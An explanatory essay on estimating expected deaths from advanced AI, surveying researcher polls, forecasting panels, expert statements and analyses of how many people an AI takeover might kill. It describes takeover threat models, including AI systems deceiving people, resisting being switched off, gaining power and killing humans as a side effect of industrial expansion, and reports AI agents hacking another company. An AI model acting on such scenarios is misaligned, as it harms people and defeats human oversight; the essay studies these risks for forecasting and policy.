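Superhuman AI would be a new technology, a new kind of intelligent agent and a possible cause of extinction, and each description suggests a different set of past events to compare it with. Forecasters call these sets reference classes. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff collected several of them. His estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the reference classes. He described the exercise as rough and meant the results as starting points.

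He gave the most weight to cases in which a more capable species appeared. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a very high risk. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven never caused an extinction. Averaging over all eight lowers the estimate to 6.25%, and averaging over 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.11%. We can't tell from the fossil record which group is the right comparison for AI.

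Past inventions are a more natural comparison, but none has ever caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on one's starting assumption. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical one, which gives the next invention a 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) risk of causing extinction after n harmless ones. If seven earlier inventions looked threatening, the next has a 6.25% chance of killing everyone. If 80 did, the chance is about 0.6%. The result therefore depends mostly on how many past inventions one counts as threatening.

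How he averaged the classes made an even bigger difference. A weighted ordinary average gave 3.75% over fifty years, more than a hundred times the 0.03% from a geometric average, which very small estimates pull down sharply. His work is still useful against extreme confidence, because most of the classes don't support a chance of extinction above 50%, and few make the risk small enough to ignore.

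Every estimate of extinction risk from the past is also limited because no human could have recorded a human extinction. This makes our survival weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a thousand species like ours had arisen on different planets and all but one had died out, historians on the last planet would still look back on an unbroken record of survival. Our species is about 300,000 years old. If the curve's rate of 0.0002 extinctions a year had applied throughout, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a trillion trillion, but our survival is weaker evidence against that rate than this figure suggests.

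This problem, known as observer selection, matters much less for smaller disasters. One commenter in *No peace in our time?*, a discussion of war statistics, argues that it doesn't measurably distort the record of smaller wars, though a third world war would be different. Enough people survive a catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity to write it down, so this objection doesn't apply to Steinhardt's rate for those events. Fossils of other species also help, because humans can count extinctions that they weren't part of. But this evidence mostly concerns natural dangers, and Freitas-Groff notes that observers may tend to find themselves in worlds where natural risks are low compared with the risks they create.

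Steinhardt thinks AI will raise the rate of catastrophes above its historical level. In the published version of his study, *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, he argues that AI resembles the causes of past catastrophes. Like a disease, it can copy itself and adapt quickly, and humans have evolved no defences against it. Like an army, it could act in large coordinated groups, possibly much larger than people can manage. It could also put people out of work and so cause political unrest, which contributed to some of the worst famines and wars. He doesn't consider AI's being a new technology a reason for alarm, because no new technology has yet caused a catastrophe by his strict definition.

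He accepts that AI might prevent some disasters, by helping with famine or climate change, but he doesn't think this outweighs the dangers. His base rate, which comes from the historical record, is a 5% chance over 25 years of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, and he adds 10 percentage points for AI. Two thirds of his 15% total therefore comes from his judgement about a technology with no comparable history.

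## How likely do forecasters and researchers think it is?

In the most carefully organised forecasts, the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 ranges from about 2% to 12%. These forecasts give lower figures for extinction, while some people who work on AI safety give much higher figures for both. All these numbers are opinions, and they are hard to compare because people who seem to disagree have often answered different questions.

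### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the middle half of the answers fell between 1% and 25%.

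That 10% covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them. The question also had no time limit, so someone who expects a disaster in the year 2300 could answer 90%.

The survey also had a low response rate. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If they were twice as likely to reply as the others, people with such views would make up only 34% of the researchers invited, and the median for the whole group would be below 10%. But the sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which employ some of the most worried researchers and now publish less at those venues.

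The median has risen from 5% to 10% since the 2023 survey, but researchers' opinions may have changed only slightly. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can double the median.

The 2023 survey is more useful for seeing how much the wording matters. As AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains, the group assigned researchers at random to different versions of the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the results:

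| Version of the 2023 question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% |

The third answer should not be higher than the first. If people lose control of an advanced AI and it wipes them out, AI advances have caused their extinction, so the first version covers every case in the third and others. Different researchers answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random assignment should make the groups similar. The likely explanation is that a disaster seems more believable when the question describes how it would happen.

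### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The panel consists of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them for the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI. Its definition, which set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, was almost the same as the 2022 tournament's.

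The forecasters answered for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
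| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought faster progress was more dangerous because it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

Each row assumes a particular speed of progress, so neither is a forecast of what will happen. Getting a single figure requires deciding how likely each scenario is. If only these two are considered, the figure is 6% by 2100 when they are equally likely and 4% when rapid progress has a one-in-four chance.

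In an earlier LEAP survey, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like the rapid-progress scenario. This figure can't serve as the missing weight because it isn't the probability the experts gave to rapid progress. A person who was certain of slow progress might still expect a quarter of their colleagues to disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the 23% as an ordinary probability and corrected it after criticism, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

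The panel answered before the public learned that AI agents at OpenAI had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, that summer. The panelists might give higher figures now.

### Statements from inside the AI companies

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI in line with human intentions, agreed that AI could kill all humans. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He was not speaking for Anthropic, and he later said that the risk from existing models was low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

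Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and nobody coordinates a slowdown. Somebody who expects regulation could accept Williams's figure and still think extinction is unlikely.

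In November, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that, within the next year, misaligned AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead or enslaved or because of side effects such as a major war, as quoted by Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*. This outcome is much broader than the one Hubinger estimated, since most people could survive some of those futures. Paul Christiano, who gave separate estimates for several outcomes in 2023, gave no new number, but he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

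The figure of 10% comes up repeatedly, but for different outcomes and deadlines. The researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 10% chance of human extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline. The LEAP experts gave a 10% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid. Hubinger was far more pessimistic, giving a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by 2036. Even with rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gives only a 5% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050.

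The meaning of "catastrophe" also needs checking. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The examples given of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The LEAP definition requires more than 800 times as many deaths, and a purely financial loss need not kill anyone.

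Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a 2026 meeting on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. People who attend events about AI risk are probably more worried about it than people who don't, so these results mainly describe the attendees.

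*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their answers agree with those of human researchers, but this is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same human writing, which probably includes discussion of these surveys. For the same reason, the 241 answers aren't independent of one another.

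### The 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts of catastrophic risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in various risks first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams with others from their own group, and finally worked in mixed teams. The organisers wanted to see whether participants would come to agree if they explained their reasons to each other.

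The AI specialists and superforecasters remained far apart. Their median forecasts for AI by 2100 were:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts thought extinction caused by AI was a quarter as likely as a global catastrophe caused by AI, and the superforecasters thought it was less than a fifth as likely. Shortening the time horizon lowers the estimates more. The experts gave a global catastrophe caused by AI a 0.35% chance by 2030, and the superforecasters gave it 0.01%.

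Neither tournament question was about the probability that AI would kill most people, but the two figures from each group set rough limits on it. That probability should fall somewhere between 3% and 12% for the experts, and between 0.38% and 2.13% for the superforecasters. Christiano's 20% is one of the few estimates that use the threshold of most people dying.

About 42% of the tournament's experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The experts were therefore not a neutral sample of people who know about AI, and another group of AI specialists might have given lower figures. This doesn't make the experts wrong, since people may join a movement because they already find its arguments convincing.

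In 2025, the institute checked the tournament's forecasts on shorter-term questions whose answers were by then known. It found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI systems also achieved results on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading that the experts had given a 21% to 44% chance and the superforecasters 7% to 20%.

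This is a reason, though not a strong one, to trust the superforecasters a little less about AI. All four mistakes may come from a single error about the general speed of progress, and predicting a test score is a different task from predicting whether an AI will kill people. But the LEAP experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. Anyone who shares that view and finds that AI has improved faster than they expected should raise their estimate of the risk.

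### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants were all specialists in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

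Their definition was narrower than Nick Bostrom's. It covered only human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not have counted.

The two groups spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments, but neither changed its view much. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find AI systems that could copy themselves, acquire resources and resist being switched off, but the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about 1 point.

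Most of the disagreement was about what would happen later. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at most work by 2100. The sceptics expected this to happen gradually, giving people time to notice and fix problems. They also wanted very strong evidence before believing that a species that had survived everything so far would die out this century. The worried participants thought an AI more capable than humans could easily end up with goals of its own and enough power to pursue them. They didn't think humanity's past survival was much evidence that it would survive such a system.

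When the institute asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years, most of the gap disappeared. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics doubted that AI would destroy humanity within a single lifetime, but they were not confident that it would turn out well.

### Mean or median?

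An estimate of expected deaths based on a survey depends on how the answers are combined into a single probability. In the 100-year version of the 2023 AI Impacts question, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. If all of that probability represented deaths, using the mean instead of the median would nearly triple the expected deaths.

The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter of them answered 1% or less, another quarter between 1% and 10%, and a third quarter between 10% and 25%. Even if everyone in each of these groups had given the highest answer in its range, together they would have contributed only 9 percentage points to the mean of 18.3%. The most worried quarter must therefore have given an average answer of at least 37%, and their answers must account for more than half of the mean.

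In 2022, a writer called Froolow argued in *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the usual estimates were too high because they left out this kind of uncertainty. In his model, AI causes a catastrophe only if several things all go wrong, so the risk is the product of several probabilities. People usually multiply one best guess for each step. Froolow used the whole range of guesses for each step and found a typical risk of about 1.6%, much lower than the usual figures.

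A simplified version with three steps shows how this works. Suppose each step has a probability of either 90% or 10%, we have no idea which, and the steps are independent. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 10% in seven of the eight combinations. The geometric mean, a common way to find a typical value when numbers differ by large factors, is 2.7%. But the ordinary average is 12.5%, and most of that comes from the one combination in which every step is likely. Froolow argues that we probably live in one of the safer worlds, which is true in this example.

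The standard reply uses two coins. One lands heads half the time and the other lands heads once in 200 tosses. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it, and if it lands heads, 1,000 people die. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 5%, which suggests 50 expected deaths. But if this happened 2,000 times, about 1,000 tosses would use the first coin and give about 500 heads, and the other 1,000 would give about 5. That makes about 505 heads, or just over 25% of tosses. The expected deaths per toss are therefore about 250, which matches the ordinary average of the two probabilities and not the geometric mean.

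The reply is right about expected deaths. Someone unsure how high the risk is should average the possible values, weighting each by how likely they think it is. Froolow's low figure is instead an estimate of the most probable level of risk.

The coin example doesn't prove that the mean of a survey is the right figure. We know that each coin has a one-in-two chance of being tossed, but we don't know how likely each researcher is to be right. Taking the mean assumes they are all equally likely to be right. The mean is also more sensitive to careless answers that are too high than to ones that are too low. If one person in a hundred types 50% to mean "I have no idea" but would have said 1% after some thought, the mean rises by about half a percentage point. A careless 0% from someone who would have said 1% lowers it by only a hundredth of a point.

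The mean is a better starting point than the median for calculating expected deaths, but only after a reader has decided how much weight the extreme answers deserve. The forecasts from LEAP and the 2022 tournament are medians, so they are probably lower than the mean of the forecasters' answers.

### Are these probabilities reliable?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore such probability estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay reposted in 2026, they argue that people trust a probability because it usually comes from a tested method. An insurer can count past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a 10% chance of extinction from AI a guess, even though it looks like a measurement, because the forecaster has no past cases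 to count and no accepted theory to calculate from.

They object partly on political grounds. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and that citizens can't check an explanation like "a forecaster felt that it was 10%". They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP project.

The public's estimates depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% with one form of the question and 1 in 15 million with another, a 750,000-fold difference. Wording affects experts' answers too, though less. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098.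 The two dates should be close, and AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap.

Long-range forecasts are also very hard to test. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, says that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Hubinger's claim barely meets that standard. If everyone is still alive in 2036, that won't disprove it, because his figure allowed for a nearly 90% chance of that outcome, and if everyone has died, nobody will be left to check it.

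It would be no easier to tell which of the two groups in the 2023 collaboration was right. If the worried group's 20% risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, it comes to about 0.29% a year, which implies about a 97% chance of ten safe years. The sceptics would put that chance at 99.98%. Someone who started out thinking both groups equally likely to be right should, after ten safe years, raise the sceptics' chance of being right only from 50% to 50.7%.

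The main reply is that people can't avoid making a judgement. A government that does nothing about AI is acting as if the risk were small or impossible to reduce, and it has no record of past AI takeovers to support that belief either. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people should state such beliefs openly. Once people write down a number, an outcome and a date, others can see what they disagree about. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects treating "speculative" risks as a separate category that governments can deal with later.

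Although this reply shows that some probability is unavoidable, it doesn't show that any particular estimate is accurate. A forecaster who can defend a range of 1–10% has no good reason to prefer 4% to 6%. The estimates do seem good enough to rule out treating the risk as zero, since even the sceptics in the collaboration put it at about 1 in 800.

Forecasters can also be tested on smaller disasters. The median LEAP expert gives a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, has AI forecasters predict death tolls from a thousand people to a tenth of humanity. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026) reports that they put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If forecasters are badly wrong about smaller disasters,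 people will have a reason to distrust their forecasts of larger ones. Success would be less informative, because a superintelligent AI might kill everybody without causing a series of smaller disasters first.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. He adds that nobody knows how far this skill extends to less ordinary questions, including conditional ones such as LEAP's questions about what would happen if AI progress were rapid.

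Human forecasters of AI have a similar problem. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, predicted, year by year, how AI would develop up to 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that his technical predictions mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. The number of people an advanced AI might kill depends on politics as well as technology, because governments could stop companies from building it, or start a war over who gets it first.

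## If AI took control, how many people would die?

An AI takeover could kill everyone, some people or nobody. Expected deaths are therefore the probability of takeover multiplied by the world's population and by the average share of people a takeover would kill, with each kind of takeover weighted by its likelihood. At today's population, a 10% chance of takeover means 830 million expected deaths if every takeover kills everyone, or 415 million if takeovers kill half of humanity on average.

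Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI could contribute to a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile. In their framework, severity depends partly on how much access the AI has to outside systems and whether people keep the means to recover.

Multiplying the chance of a bad outcome by the whole population can more than double the estimate of expected deaths, as Paul Christiano's figures show. He gave a 20% chance of most people dying and later added that this was fairly close to his estimate of the average share of people killed, which implies about 1.7 billion expected deaths at today's population. Multiplying his 46% chance of an irreversibly spoiled future by the whole population would instead give 3.8 billion.

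People might also die long after the takeover. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, models extinction as a separate hazard that begins when AI takes over. If that hazard were a constant 1% a year, the chance that humanity survives for t years would be e^(−0.01t). The chance of extinction would then be 33% within 40 years of the takeover and 95% within 300 years. If the takeover happened in 2060, a forecast that ended in 2100 would leave out most of the risk.

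### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, guessed in its 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that if AI took control, about half of the people now living would die on average, and there would be a 25% chance of extinction.

He defines extinction and death in unusual ways. Extinction means that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if their minds are changed without their consent so thoroughly that they become someone else. He thinks such outcomes are unlikely, but the death toll of a war or plague would not include them.

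Greenblatt considers three causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average, including in extinction |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
| An active wish to kill | 4% | An 8% chance that many people die, including in extinction |

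After the AI systems had won, they might build so many factories and power plants that they boiled the oceans or used up the living world for energy and materials. People would die as a side effect, as animals do when a forest is cleared for farmland.

AI systems might kill many people during a takeover if doing so helped them gain or keep power. Greenblatt thinks weaker systems would probably kill more people, because humans would pose a greater threat to them. Failed attempts could also be deadly. But killing might provoke a stronger response, and a patient AI could do better by gathering power slowly. Greenblatt points out that human coups usually kill only a small share of a country's people. Several readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule over, but an AI with enough robots wouldn't. This weakens the comparison, though it doesn't show that killing most people would be an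 AI's best strategy.

In Greenblatt's estimate, an AI actively wanting to kill people is the least important cause of death. AI training data contains a lot about people, so a system might develop strong preferences about them, including harmful ones. But he expects that most systems would settle on less specific goals if they thought about it.

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or about 22.5% if the causes are independent, and he rounds this to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people would die. The total is therefore:

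(25% × 100%) + (75% × 35%) = 25% + 26% = 51%

Greenblatt doesn't show how he reached 35%, but his other figures roughly support it. They imply that, in cases without extinction, industrial expansion kills about 16% of people and the takeover kills about 21%. An active wish by the AI to kill people might add 3%. If these causes are independent, about 64% of people survive all three and 36% die.

He calls the topic "very speculative" and his work "pretty low-effort notes". He also ran out of time to discuss in detail why an AI might want to keep people alive, though much of his estimate depends on that question. The result is best read as a way to organise the problem, with one person's guesses filled in.

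### Why a very small concern might be enough

Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion would kill everyone if the AI systems had no reason to keep people alive. But he thinks keeping them alive would take very few resources. The systems could build shelters and move people into them before the Earth became uninhabitable. He expects this to delay the expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month.

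An AI that wanted to use as much of the universe as possible would lose some resources by delaying, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of the resources the AI would eventually have. Leaving the Earth habitable would mean giving up more resources than building shelters would, but probably still less than a billionth. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore accept these losses.

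He gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least this much concern, and a 20% chance that this concern would still fail to save people. Impatient systems might refuse to wait even a month. Rival systems racing each other might be unable to risk the delay. Or an AI might never get around to such a small priority, as often happens in human organisations. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then raises the chance of survival a little because some systems might care much more, and others might not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large share of humanity.

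The same small concern would offer little protection during the takeover, because sparing people then might make the AI lose, whereas sparing them after it had won would only cause a short delay. Christiano also thought that people's survival would depend mainly on AI systems caring a little about them, and his figures imply that about half of takeovers would kill most people. The two estimates agree, but they rely on similar reasoning, so the agreement adds little evidence.

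Greenblatt expects some of this concern to come from the AI itself and some from trade. An AI might later meet aliens who would reward it for having kept humans alive. He also considers "acausal trade", a proposed kind of bargain between parties who can never communicate but who each act on a prediction of what the other will do. Nobody has ever observed either kind of trading partner. When a reader asked how much of his case depended on trade, he said perhaps 60%, with the other 40% coming from the AI's own concern.

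Another reader questioned whether an AI that cared only slightly about humans would give up anything for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, and such an AI might prefer the galaxy.

Greenblatt replied that he meant a concern strong enough to make that sacrifice, and that most people wouldn't wipe out an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. His answer makes the assumption clearer but doesn't show that AI systems would share this human restraint. They might learn it from human writing, or learn to describe it without acting on it.

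### The case that nearly everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would almost certainly cause human extinction. According to Briefly's *Why AI Won't (Plausibly) Kill Everyone*, which summarises a critic's response, their argument starts with AI research leading to computers that are more intelligent than any human and develop their own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to be strange ones that nobody chose. If the best way to achieve those goals does not involve people, a system with enough power would have no reason to leave people the land, energy and materials they need.

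Soares replied to Greenblatt that any weak preferences an AI had about humans would probably become distorted. The AI might want something related to people, but something other than existing people would probably satisfy that want best. One reader gave the example of an AI that runs crude simulations of humans who praise its work all day. The AI would have learned something about pleasing people from its training, but nobody alive would benefit.

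He was also sceptical about trade. He thought Greenblatt had given a high probability to a narrow outcome, and that most versions of it would involve something people would call death. For example, an AI might record people's minds, let their bodies die and sell the copies to aliens billions of years later. Greenblatt already counts this as death unless the people concerned would accept it on reflection, and doubts that such cases change his figures much.

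Changing only the chance that an AI would care can bring Greenblatt's method close to Soares's conclusion. Greenblatt put that chance at 85%, but one reader who accepted the basic argument put it at no more than 10–15%. If the chance is 12.5%, and an AI that cares still saves people 80% of the time, people would be saved in only 10% of takeovers, and expansion would kill most or all of humanity in close to 90%.

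Nobody has observed an AI system with that much power, so we have no evidence that could settle which figure is right. Greenblatt's 50% is a reasonable middle case, but it should not be the only one. With a 10% chance of takeover and today's population, expected deaths are about 208 million if a takeover would kill 25% of people on average, and 747 million if it would kill 90%. Greenblatt thinks a difference of this size shouldn't change people's actions much, partly because he and Soares agree that a takeover would permanently ruin humanity's future even if people survived.

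### Could AI kill everyone?

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Its 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to kill them all, and tried to prove itself wrong.

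The team studied nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the population.

RAND's team could not rule out extinction from disease, though a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and isolated communities would be especially hard for it to reach. The heating scenario was the biggest challenge to RAND's hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND concluded that certain industrial gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, but that it was unclear how AI would help bring this about.

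In all three scenarios, an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: aim for it, control important physical systems, deceive or persuade people for long enough, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. RAND concluded that extinction was implausible unless somebody or something intended it, and very difficult even then. Vermeer nevertheless thinks developers could plausibly create an AI capable of all four, perhaps by accident.

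A separate argument for human survival is that AI would still need people to keep it running. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps disagreements about AI risk, attributes this argument to a single speaker, who expects superintelligent AI to arrive before AI can maintain itself without human infrastructure. On this view, if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop working and some people would survive. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden extinction in the near future, but an AI already in control could wait until robots could replace its human workers.

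Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes a similar objection to the RAND study. It argues that an AI with lasting control would be in no hurry and could even order some people to kill others. RAND mostly examined attacks on a world that humans still ran, whereas Greenblatt's analysis starts after humans have lost control. Industrial expansion, his largest source of deaths, also doesn't require the AI to want anyone dead. Extinction could therefore be very hard to cause with today's weapons, as Vermeer argues, and still be fairly likely after a takeover, as Greenblatt argues.

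RAND's finding also has little effect on expected deaths, because the team considered only human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would not count as extinction, but it would kill almost as many people as one that killed everyone.

### Smaller catastrophes

AI could also cause mass deaths without taking control, by helping people make weapons. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Misuse doesn't require a system capable of taking control, so it could cause deaths sooner.

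In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

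The rise of 1.2 percentage points is a fivefold increase, but it would add only 1,200 expected deaths a year if each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people. By comparison, a 1% chance of an AI takeover with Greenblatt's average death toll comes to 41.5 million expected deaths.

The true figure for epidemics must be higher, because 100,000 is the minimum toll. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models attacks by individuals. It estimates that more capable AI could raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Another version of the report has a smaller increase, from 0.1% to 0.6%, and about 10,000 expected deaths, which gives about 2 million per epidemic.

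A heavier tail would raise the total much further. Cirillo and Taleb's curve for past epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths gave an average toll of 20.1 million. The table applies these averages to the specialists' rise in risk:

| Average deaths per epidemic | Extra expected deaths a year | Years needed to reach 41.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,200 | About 35,000 |
| 1.4 million | About 17,000 | About 2,500 |
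| 20.1 million | About 241,000 | About 170 |

The annual risk is the same in every row, but the expected deaths differ 200-fold. A few extreme events can account for most of that difference. If one epidemic in a thousand killed half of humanity, such epidemics would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, over forty times the 1,200 in the first row. The specialists forecast only whether an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, not how many more. Past epidemics may be a poor guide to that number, since an engineered disease could spread further than a natural one or fail to spread at all.

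## How are expected deaths over 80 years calculated?

When a danger is spread over many years, it helps to divide the expected deaths by the length of the period, which gives an average for each year:

expected deaths per year = probability × severity × population ÷ horizon in years

*Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), a commentary on how experts explain risks to the public, compares two hazards. One has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. The other kills 50 people somewhere in the country every year. The first has 500 expected deaths over the decade (a tenth of 5,000), or 50 a year, the same as the second.

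The table applies the formula to the whole world over 80 years. It uses a round population of 8 billion, which makes the results about 4% lower than they would be with the 2026 population.

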